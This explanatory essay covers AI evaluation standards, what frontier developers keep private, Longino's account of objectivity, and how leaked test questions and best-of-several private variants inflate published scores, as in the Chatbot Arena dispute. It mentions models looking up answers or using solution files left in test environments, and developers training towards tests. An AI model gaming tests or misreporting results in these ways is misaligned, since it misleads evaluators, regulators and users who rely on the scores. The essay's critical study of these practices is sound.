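# Setting and checking AI evaluation standards when developers keep model information private

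## What AI evaluation standards are and what developers keep private

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used mainly to compare AI systems. Companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, customers choose between products partly based on them, and some laws now refer to them. An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for how people design, run, report or check an evaluation.

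Standards for testing AI are new. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide for voluntary use, and said in it that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Six months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guide is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test a model or a company's practices and that the developer neither owns nor governs.

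*Under the radar?* (2024), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with 16 experts and found no agreement on what "evaluation" covers. Some people mean tests of the model alone, while others include its effects on users and society.

Even if a standard specifies every step of a test, outsiders may struggle to check whether a company followed it, because the company often holds the evidence. This is especially true of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

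### One test from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can hack. It was founded in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its tools is a suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The suite has four difficulty levels, according to The Decoder's trade-press article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

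An evaluator must first decide what to measure. "Hacking ability" is too vague, since a model that solves isolated puzzles may still fail against a company's defended network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network) advises evaluators to state the test's purpose, then define the construct, which is the specific capability they intend to measure, and what the test leaves out. The AI Security Institute does something similar for its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain many attacks together. It states that the ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. A standard could require such statements. An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the score can make almost any result look reassuring, so a standard could also require evaluators to decide in advance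 which score would worry them, as Bogen (2025) recommended in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The institute built its advanced tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The tasks include reverse engineering, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. A standard can set how many tasks a test needs, how widely they range in difficulty and what human performance to use for comparison. Difficulty matters because a test becomes less useful as models master its tasks. By May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 99% of the practitioner-level tasks and 71.4% of the expert-level ones, so the practitioner level could do little to distinguish strong models. A standard can also address contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. The International Network suggests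 keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

Evaluators then run the test through a test harness, which is the software, prompts and tools they use to give the model the test and score it. More reasoning effort generally raises scores. A model with its safeguards switched on may refuse a hacking task it could have solved. The same model can have materially different abilities when served by different hosting companies. The International Network wants evaluators to record all of these settings, as well as the ones they tried and dropped.

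It also warns evaluators against tuning their prompts on the questions used for the reported score. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five items for exploration and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and to leave the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run. The guide leaves most of the problems specific to testing autonomous agents to other documents, but many of its practices also apply there. For a 95-task suite, the rule would leave between 19 and 28 tasks for the reported score. With 25 tasks and a 70% success rate, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about nine percentage points, so an evaluator would struggle to rank two models eight points apart.

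A model solves a capture-the-flag task by finding hidden text, and its score depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt. It scores about 20% under pass@1, which allows one attempt. Under pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if the attempts are independent. A standard can specify which figure evaluators report. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and the International Network advises them to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones. It also advises them to read transcripts, because models sometimes look up answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment.

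A good report lets an outsider reconstruct all this. The International Network's list of what to record includes full logs, the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and every setting. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) focuses more on social context. It includes who built the test and who ran it, whom the results affect, what limits on access applied, and either a replication package or an explanation of why there is none.

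Developers and regulators then act on the result. A developer may hold a model back, or add safeguards and release it. A regulator may use the score to decide which rules apply. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list several places where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks, including in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations did not reliably change companies' release decisions. A standard could tie particular scores to particular actions, and it could give results an expiry date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to the system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

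### Who needs the result

Developers want tests that take few resources to run, so that they can use them repeatedly during training, and they also want good scores to publish at launch. These uses conflict because the hard tests that help engineers make it more difficult to get the scores that the marketing department wants.

Governments need results that they can compare across companies and that address a specific danger, such as whether a model makes a cyberattack easier to carry out. Academics need to be able to repeat the test, which requires the code and the prompts. They also need continued access to the same model after newer ones are released, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Professional evaluators need access, time, and terms that leave them free to report a bad result.

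*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that business users mostly rely on the numbers developers publish rather than running their own tests. These users need to know whether those numbers predict performance on their own work. A firm that screens job applicants may care most about never missing a strong candidate or about never passing a weak one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a model makes each kind of error.

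The people a model affects include some who never use it, such as a tenant or job applicant whose application it helps to sort. They need evaluation results for people like themselves, and some say in what counts as harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that affected communities had little part in designing or running evaluations. Civil rights groups have tried to take part in the process through public comment. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) welcomed NIST's work on validity and reproducibility and suggested ways to expand it.

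### What developers keep private

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest inventory of what developers disclose, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. It fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators, keeping only nine unchanged and making several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025. The scores cover the flagship models of mid-2025, so they are more reliable as evidence of the general pattern of secrecy than of any one company's current practice.

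| What developers withhold | What the 13 companies disclosed in 2025 | What outsiders then cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Eight gave none of the five basic facts about it, such as size and mix of languages; none reported its overlap with test questions | Contamination |
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | Five released them | What happens inside the model, including abilities that prompting fails to bring out |
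| Post-training methods (the later training that shapes a raw model into a product) | About half described their training stages and objectives; seven listed the capabilities they optimised for | Whether the developer trained towards the test |
| Compute | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount for the final training run | How much of a gain comes from scale and how much from method |
| Internal test suites | Two released code and prompts for capability tests, one for risk tests | Whether the result repeats |
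| Unfavourable or unreported results | Four published risk-test results at release | Whether the published scores are a selection |
| Exact version tested | All kept a public change log, but at least six disclosed no protocol for versions | Whether the public model is the one that took the test |

Outsiders can see when a company has not released a model's weights or training data, but public information rarely shows whether it softened or withheld a negative finding, as Brundage and colleagues point out. What companies publish gives a partial clue. Of the 13 companies, 12 released capability results, which help to sell a model, but only the four in the table released risk results on time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rare for frontier models.

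Third parties can fill some of these gaps by testing models themselves. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most from third parties. They found that third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could report with authority on where the data came from, what the model cost and who moderated content.

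How much an outsider can check also depends on access. Black-box access lets them only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Some writers define white-box access more broadly. Charnock and colleagues include the ability to retrain the model, but treat facts about its training data separately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, defines white-box access to include the training data and the pipeline that produced the model.

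### What open weights leave hidden

The choice of definition matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can run such a model, examine its internal activity, retrain it and keep a fixed copy. People who run their own fixed copy can be nearly certain which version they are using, although a hosting company may still serve a degraded one. The architecture usually becomes public too. In the transparency index, all five companies with open-weight flagship models scored at least 75% on basic information about the model, while six of the eight with closed flagships scored zero.

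Developers that release a model's weights can still keep information about its training data private. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 out of 100 on the whole index, below the average for all 13 companies. They disclosed the size of their training data but not its mix of languages or subjects. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. IBM, which scored 95, was the only company to release code that outsiders could use to train and run its model, but even IBM did not report overlap between training data and test questions. Under the forensic definition, a researcher who downloads a typical open-weight model does not have white-box access. The researcher can measure what the model does and look inside it, but cannot confirm from the release whether its training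 data included the test questions.

### Reasons for secrecy, and whom they exclude

Competition is the most familiar reason for keeping model information private. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies regard their computing infrastructure as an advantage over rivals, and training recipes are valuable for the same reason. This justifies withholding details from the public, because rivals would see them too, but not from a vetted evaluator under contract. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and would-be acquirers. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies can reduce that risk by showing each evaluator only what the job requires.

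Developers can reasonably refuse to give almost anyone, including evaluators, a copy of closed weights, because anyone who steals that copy has the model. But this security risk is a poor reason to refuse inspection. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators run some white-box analyses without receiving the weights, as well as on-site reading rooms for sensitive documents.

Developers have the strongest case for keeping information from the public when publishing it could help someone do harm. They already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators who test for those dangers need these details, so it makes sense to restrict who sees them. Even a screened evaluator could turn malicious and use a model that has no safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that personnel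 checks, activity logs and temporary accounts can probably contain such risks, though they base this on practice in other industries, not on trials with frontier models.

Users' conversations and personal details in training data deserve protection from the public and, in raw form, from most evaluators. An evaluator who wants to know how people use a model can often work from totals or anonymised samples. Anthropic has published findings drawn from a million consumer conversations, so a developer can report how people use its model while keeping their conversations confidential.

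Test questions need to be kept private because published questions can leak into training data. A developer can show its private questions to a vetted evaluator without spoiling them, provided the evaluator doesn't share them with other companies. The evaluator also has good reason to hide its own questions from the developer. NIST (2026) does this in a programme launched in July, which runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sealed-off environment.

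Developers also keep information private because they fear being sued. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues think that such litigation discourages companies from describing their training data. They add that publishing a risk report could increase a company's liability to people whom the model harms. This fear is real and extends to sharing information with vetted evaluators, whose findings might surface in court. But it is a weak justification for secrecy, even towards the public, because an injured person may need exactly the information that the company fears to see in court. A company can reasonably negotiate how an evaluator stores and words its findings, but the risk of a lawsuit doesn't justify refusing the check.

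Developers keep some information private without any such reason. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers said they gave disclosures about social impact low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depended on them. IBM met all 34 of the index's indicators on data, compute and other inputs, so a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to enterprises and reported that its model cost about $10 million, which makes its openness weak evidence of what a frontier developer could publish without loss.

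## What fair criticism of a standard requires

Even if a developer published everything about a test, including the model's training data and every transcript, careful people could still disagree about what the result meant. The philosopher Helen Longino built an account of objectivity around this kind of disagreement in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She holds that objectivity belongs more to communities than to individuals, because even an honest and rigorous researcher can miss her own biases. On her account, a result becomes objective by surviving criticism from people who see things differently.

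### How the same evidence can support different conclusions

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino starts from the gap between data and the hypotheses that explain them, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone behave differently. This finding is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones drive such processes and aren't by-products of them. Longino calls a premise like this a background assumption. She argues that these assumptions are neither self-evident nor logically true, and that scientists usually rely on them without saying so.

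A similar gap separates a test score from a claim about danger. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks. An evaluator who concludes from this that the model could help someone break into a company's network has to assume that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the model hadn't seen the solutions in training. A critic who doubts either assumption can reject the conclusion while accepting the score.

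Longino thinks that social values enter science through these background assumptions. An evaluator who wants a launch to go ahead may take a model's refusal to help with hacking as a sign that the model is safe. A security researcher who has watched attackers rephrase their requests probably won't, though both may be sincere. In Longino's view, no mechanical procedure can remove these assumptions or the values that come with them, so people have to find them by criticising one another.

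Longino's gap exists even when everyone has the same data. Secrecy adds a more ordinary problem, because some assumptions behind a score are facts the developer could check. For example, it could search its training data for the test questions. Other assumptions, such as that a puzzle resembles a real attack, require judgement, and no disclosure would settle them. Outsiders who lack the facts have to argue about both kinds of assumption at once.

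### Longino's four norms

Longino proposes four norms that a community must meet for its criticism to be effective. One is that the community has public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. People take their own background assumptions for granted, so others need a place to point them out.

The community must also show uptake, meaning that its members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds. This stops an influential researcher from hearing objections and carrying on as before, though she can still defend her view with new data or a better argument. Longino adds that when a critic shows that an assumption lacks firm support, researchers can keep the assumption as long as they acknowledge this and become less confident in it.

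Researchers and their critics can both appeal to shared public standards, which include the aims of the research, its methods, its ethical guidelines and some of its background assumptions. These standards prevent researchers from dismissing objections merely because they dislike them, and critics from objecting on a whim. The standards are themselves open to criticism, and they keep their authority only while they serve the community's aims.

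The last norm is equality of intellectual authority among varied perspectives, which Longino later called "tempered equality". People with similar backgrounds tend to have similar blind spots, so a community that listens only to some of its members will miss errors. *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (Freedman, 2009) quotes a passage in which Longino calls the exclusion of women and some racial minorities from science "a cognitive failing" as well as a social injustice.

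The variety of critics matters as well as their number. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of noticing a hidden flaw. If their chances are independent, three critics will find it 27% of the time and thirty will find it 96% of the time. But if all thirty had the same training, and that training keeps them from noticing it, adding more critics like them hardly helps. Longino warns that an assumption shared by a whole community may even grow stronger, because it seems to have survived criticism. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which requires surviving criticism from every perspective inside the community, from broad justification, which also requires surviving criticism from outside.

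The philosopher Anna Leuschner found this account circular. A community needs objective standards to decide whose perspectives are relevant, but it needs those perspectives before its standards can be objective. Eigi, in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, replies that people can share norms without sharing every belief or method, and that they need only treat one another as people they owe answers to. Her example is the 2005 Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, in which indigenous people reviewed and wrote parts of a scientific report without first having to adopt all of the scientists' standards. On this reading, a tenants' group with no machine-learning expertise could help write a standard for testing AI, as long as the group and the engineers had to answer each other's objections.

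### A measure is reliable only for a purpose

Longino's norms describe how people should argue about a measure. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (2026), Carole Lee, a philosopher at the University of Washington, adds an account of what they should argue about. She writes about AI tools that assess science, such as models that predict whether a study's findings will hold up. Under the norm she calls Critically Engaged Pragmatism, scientists should vigorously scrutinise what such a tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose.

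Lee takes an example from the philosopher Julian Reiss. One way to measure consumer prices is to track the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Another is to ask how much income people need to stay equally well off, given that they can switch to cheaper goods when prices rise. The second method gives a lower figure for inflation. Reiss thinks it suits updating Social Security benefits, while the fixed basket may be better for estimating basic living costs. Lee concludes that people should choose an index that suits their purpose and stop asking which one measures "the" price level.

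People often take a measure designed for one concrete purpose, redescribe it in more abstract terms, and then use it for other purposes that the abstract description seems to cover. Lee calls this inference by false ascent. The journal impact factor began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. Some people then treated it as a measure of "scientific impact", and others went on to judge individual papers and their authors by it.

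Her main example concerns replication, in which researchers repeat a study with new data. The Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of psychology studies and reported the results under several definitions of success.

| Definition of a successful replication | Share of studies that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original | 36% |
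| The replication team judged that it had reproduced the result | 39% |
| The original effect size fell within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The old and new data together gave a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

The same replication can succeed under one definition and fail under another. Suppose an original study finds an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, so the effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero. A smaller replication also finds 0.5, but with a standard error of 0.3. Its effect is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about two, so it fails under the strictest definition. But if researchers pool the two results, weighting each by its precision, the standard error falls to 0.17 and the effect is three standard errors from zero, so the replication has strengthened the case for the original claim.

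In 2020 Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained machine-learning models on 96 of these studies to predict which ones would replicate. The models' accuracy on 317 other studies ranged from 65% to 78%. Pooled figures for human forecasters were 52% for prediction markets and 48% for surveys. The researchers labelled each study with the replication team's judgement, which was available for every study and so gave them more data. They described their model as predicting "replicability" and suggested it could improve confidence in findings.

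Lee objects that this last use needs a different measure. Someone deciding how much to trust a claim should normally consider all the evidence, as the 68% definition does. The difference between 68% and 39% implies that even a model that matched the teams' judgements perfectly would disagree with the pooled verdict on at least 29% of the studies, so better accuracy on the original labels wouldn't fix this.

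Lee acknowledges that a replication team may reasonably distrust the original data and refuse to pool it, because journals prefer significant results and this encourages researchers to report selectively. Both sides know the same facts about journals and accept the same rules of inference, yet they choose different measures. Lee turns to Longino because knowing that reliability depends on purpose doesn't settle which measure is reliable for a given purpose. People have to settle that by arguing under fair conditions.

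Lee doesn't discuss tests of AI systems, but her argument applies to them fairly easily. An evaluator might write a set of security puzzles to find out whether a model can solve isolated puzzles of that kind. A press release might then call the score "cyber capability", and an official or customer might read it as evidence about whether the model is safe to deploy. People can misuse a score in this way even when contamination hasn't distorted it.

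The choice between pass@1 and pass@5 also depends on purpose. A business that wants to leave the model unattended should look at the score for one attempt, while a government worried about an attacker who keeps trying should look at the score for five, or perhaps for far more.

### Who decides what a measure is for

Reiss thinks that the body politic should choose the purpose of measures that inform public policy. Longino includes the goals of research among the things that scientific communities should debate for themselves. Lee points out that these views imply different ways of making these tools more democratic. Reiss's approach would require finding out what the wider public wants a tool to do, while Longino's would require more open debate among the scientists who design and use it.

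Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, identifies an internal difficulty in Longino's position. Longino says that a community's goals are open to criticism, but also that the community needs to answer only criticism that bears on its goals. Mainstream economists could use the second principle to ignore feminist economists who want the field to study unpaid domestic work. Lari's solution is that people can fairly set aside objections unrelated to a research programme's goals only in discussions within that programme. When the discussion is about what the programme should be doing, critics can appeal to the broader goals of science.

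This distinction is useful for AI evaluation. Suppose a housing group complains that a benchmark of general reasoning doesn't show whether a model treats tenants unfairly. The benchmark's designers can fairly reply that they never meant to measure that. But if landlords choose models by their scores on this benchmark, the group's complaint is about what people should be testing, and the designers can't answer it by saying that the treatment of tenants was out of scope.

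When a test informs a public decision, Reiss has the better case on its purpose, because the people who bear the risk should have a say in which risks matter. Longino's kind of technical criticism can then help establish whether a particular test serves that purpose. But the public often has no control over the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) notes a similar problem with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's proposal that research agendas should follow what a well-informed representative body would choose. The proposal works at best where most research is publicly funded, and the private share has been growing. Frontier developers pay for their own internal tests and decide what those tests are for.

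### Which secrets block which norm

Critics of AI tests have plenty of ways to comment publicly, such as responding to NIST's drafts or publishing papers. But they often have too little to work with, because most developers keep their test suites and unfavourable results private. Without seeing the questions or transcripts, critics can say little except that the company should release them.

It is hard to verify whether a company has acted on criticism when it keeps version histories and internal decisions private. Suppose a critic complains that a test harness allowed the model too few attempts, and a month later the company publishes a higher score. The company may have fixed the harness, retrained the model, or tested a different version. Outsiders also can't tell whether the complaint affected the decision to release the model unless the company explains that decision.

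A standard can be public while the facts needed to apply it stay private. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and dropped, but a critic needs the company's records to show that it ignored this advice. A critic who suspects that a company chose its threshold for concern after seeing the score needs to know when the company chose it. If the company trained its model towards the test, the evidence is in its post-training objectives, which companies often keep private. A rule against contamination is just as hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can search the training data.

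Developers undermine equality of authority between themselves and outsiders when they keep weights, internal logs and usage records private. When an outsider suspects that a model has a hidden ability, the developer can reply that its staff looked inside the model and found nothing. This may be true, but the outsider has no way to contest it, however good her reasons. Giving her a seat on a committee doesn't solve this problem. Eigi warns that unless someone addresses the imbalance of power, officials and experts can invite lay people to take part and then ignore them. Companies that run joint tests with outsiders could do the same.

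### Whether the norms can survive commerce

Longino's norms may suit an older way of organising science. Fernández Pinto (2018) argues in *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* that philosophers who study the social side of science have missed how much its organisation has changed in recent decades. She evaluates two of Longino's four norms and concludes that the account has important limitations as a guide to current research. Her dissertation, *Learning from Ignorance* (2014), describes how commercialisation and privatisation have reorganised science worldwide and brought new research practices and new political tools for managing research. She draws on agnotology, the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance, and argues that philosophers need a way to evaluate privately funded research.

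Medicine has faced this problem for longer than AI has. *Addressing problems in profit-driven research* (Intemann and de Melo-Martín, 2014) describes the concern that commercial interests bias how researchers reason and design drug tests, and draw research away from pressing social needs. A company that sells a drug has reason to choose a comparison that makes the drug look better. An AI developer that designs, runs and reports its own evaluation has a similar incentive, and fewer people are in a position to object.

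Defenders of Longino can reply that her norms are ideals, so a community that fails to meet them doesn't refute them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that practices such as peer review count as objective only if they meet conditions of effectiveness. A company that hides its evidence would fail those conditions, so under her account its conclusions would rightly not count as objective. This reply shows that her account can still diagnose the problem, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants the evidence.

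Jukola (2015), in *On the Conditions for Objectivity*, offers a more practical reply. She uses two cases from biomedical science to argue that Longino's theory needs to include factors outside science. She argues that objectivity depends heavily on how research is funded, published and judged, so people who want objective results may have to change the institutions that control these things. Jukola limits her claims to research that aims at socially useful results, and AI evaluation fits that description well. On her view, when a company refuses to answer critics, the fault lies partly with the institutions that let it refuse without consequences.

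The philosopher Justin Biddle makes the related objection that Longino's account presupposes individuals who are completely open to any criticism. He argues that such people could in principle criticise their own beliefs, so they wouldn't need a community. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even they would need a community to stay objective, and she disputes Biddle's reading of Longino's view of the individual. In any case, employees with shares in the company that built a model are not completely open to criticism, which strengthens the argument for giving them critics who have no such stake.

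### Whether surviving criticism makes a result true

Karyn Freedman, whose article quotes Longino on exclusion, accepts that objectivity amounts to agreement among peers. But she denies that diverse critics bring a community closer to the truth. If "objective" means whatever survives criticism from a diverse group, an objective theory can still be false, and communities have often agreed on false theories. She concludes that the real value of diversity is political, because it exposes research to a wider range of human needs.

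According to Freedman, Longino answers that reality corrects communities that go wrong. For example, hungry people stay hungry whatever their tea leaves predict. Freedman replies that Longino assumes this kind of realism without arguing for it. Unless something guarantees that reality will correct bad standards, she says, different communities could each judge their own results superior.

Freedman asks for too much here. She grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot an unwarranted assumption, which is a reason to expect fewer errors. Longino explicitly denies that social criticism provides guarantees. The philosopher James Brown also defends diversity. Since researchers don't know exactly what their biases are, he suggests recruiting people with many different prejudices, letting them produce rival theories and choosing the best. A diverse panel can improve an AI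 test even if it isn't certain to get it right.

Longino's sharp division between political and epistemic value is also open to question. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that any account of proper scientific method includes some people and excludes others, so it orders society as well as knowledge. He thinks Longino's own account rests on a form of political liberalism, which she should defend openly. The choice of who may criticise an AI evaluation is political, even if the only aim is accuracy.

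Freedman's worry has some force in AI. Weather forecasters learn by the next day whether they were wrong, but an evaluator who wrongly declares a model incapable of a serious attack may find out only after someone uses it to carry one out. If the developer keeps records of misuse private, other evaluators may never find out. When correction comes late, criticism before release matters more, but people should also put less trust in a verdict that rests only on a panel's agreement.

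### Three answers to secrecy

Publishing everything would do most to satisfy Longino's norms, because critics would get the material they lack and companies couldn't choose who examined their work. But the benefits of openness are unlikely to outweigh the harms for attack instructions, private conversations and test questions that future models might train on. Publishing also helps only if someone has the time and computing power to check the material, and if companies respond. Lee points out that people can even turn openness into a badge, for instance by scoring researchers on the data they share. A company could earn a high transparency score by publishing thousands of files, even if it answered no objections.

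In confidential scrutiny, a few outsiders see private material and report their conclusions to everyone else. The best argument for it is that science already runs largely on trust. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig observed that in large physics experiments no single participant fully understands the evidence for the result, because each depends on the expertise of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scientists repeat only some experiments and accept many other results on trust. Anyone who rejected every claim they couldn't check personally would have to give up most of what they know.

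Philosophers disagree about whether a person can gain knowledge from someone else's testimony. Locke and Hume held that testimony is never enough, while some recent philosophers treat a qualified expert's word as evidence in itself. But even those who accept testimony usually want some reason to think the expert is trustworthy. The public would therefore need to know who chose an AI model's evaluators, who paid them and what they saw.

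A few insiders may also find more flaws than many outsiders. Suppose three evaluators with full access each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw, and thirty outsiders who see only a summary each have a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, at least one insider will find the flaw 88% of the time, and at least one outsider will find it 45% of the time. These numbers are invented, but good access can make up for a small team in this way.

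The independence assumption is the weak point. If a company chooses three evaluators with similar training, they may all miss the same thing. In Longino's terms, their approval gives the result only narrow justification, because it has survived criticism only from that small group's perspectives. Many scientists take results on trust, but rivals can usually try to repeat an experiment they doubt. Nobody can repeat a test on a secret model with secret questions unless the developer cooperates. Some philosophers have hoped that the rewards of a scientific career would deter cheating, but according to the encyclopedia, outright fraud has still occurred.

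Confidential scrutiny depends on evaluators who are competent and independent, see everything relevant and are free to report bad news. It works better if they publish their reasoning. An evaluator can keep the transcripts of a hacking test private and still explain what counted as success in the test, which assumptions link the score to real attacks and what would have changed the verdict. Outsiders can then criticise the judgements and need to trust the evaluators only about the facts.

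The third answer is to make strong claims only about models that outsiders can inspect. Lee leans this way in a footnote, where she concedes that her norm may have limited force for tools built on commercial systems that scientists can't examine or influence. Her example is the AI Scientist, a research agent that can review papers and was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its designers could improve its reviews by changing the prompts, but they couldn't modify GPT-4o itself. She suggests that models with publicly released weights would give scientists more transparency and control.

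This suggestion assumes that researchers can learn enough from a model's weights, but they may be unable to rule out contamination if the developer hides the training data. It also assumes that findings about open models apply to closed ones. A regulator may learn little about one company's closed model from a study of another company's open model, because the two were trained differently and have different safeguards.

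How much outsiders need to inspect depends on the claim. If a tester with only black-box access gets a model to break into a realistic network, she has shown that it can do so without needing to see its weights. If she fails, she has shown only that her methods didn't work on that version. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for claims that a closed model lacks a dangerous ability. These are also the claims governments most want before a release, so a government that adopted the restriction would have to obtain deeper access or decide without them.

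## How undisclosed information distorts published test results

A developer can publish an honestly measured score and still give a false impression of its model if it leaves out facts that readers need to interpret the score. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. The developer may have tested many versions and published only the best result, or chosen tests and settings that suited its model. It may also have had an undisclosed relationship with the test's maker.

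### Leaked questions

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that benchmarks split data into a training set, which developers can use however they like, and a test set for ranking the models. The ranking means little if some models have already learned the test answers.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but 10% of the questions leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. It also solves 60% of the remaining 90%, which adds 54 percentage points to the 10 from the leaked questions, so the developer publishes a score of 64%.

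A model with true ability *p* that has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions scores *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). An outsider who sees a score of 64% can't calculate *p* without knowing *c*. True ability could be 64% with no leak, or 55% with a fifth of the questions leaked. The distortion is greatest on hard tests. A model that could solve only 10% of the questions would score 19% after a 10% leak, nearly double its true ability. These figures assume that the model remembers every leaked answer and that leaked questions are as hard as the rest. If it remembered only some of the answers, the gain would be smaller.

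Benchmark questions can leak into training data without bad intent, because people post them online and developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this contamination increasingly inevitable for that reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, adds that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests, and that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years. Genuine progress and leaked answers both raise scores, so an outsider can't tell from rising scores alone which one caused the increase.

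### The best of several private variants

Most scores contain some random error, so a developer can raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten errors is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the published score is about 15 points too high on average.

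The gain grows slowly with the number of variants and in direct proportion to the spread of their scores:

| Variants tested | Expected gain, spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points | Spread of 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 42 |
| 20 | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 61 |

In 2025 this arithmetic became the subject of a public dispute about Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator (formerly LMSYS, then LMArena, now Arena) turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the operator's scale, a model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of matchups, a small advantage that can still move it several places up a crowded leaderboard.

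*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers acknowledge that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected a sample of battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. They found no private variants from academic labs.

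The researchers also tested the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The paper is inconsistent about how much a developer could gain this way. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. More variants should bring a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation.

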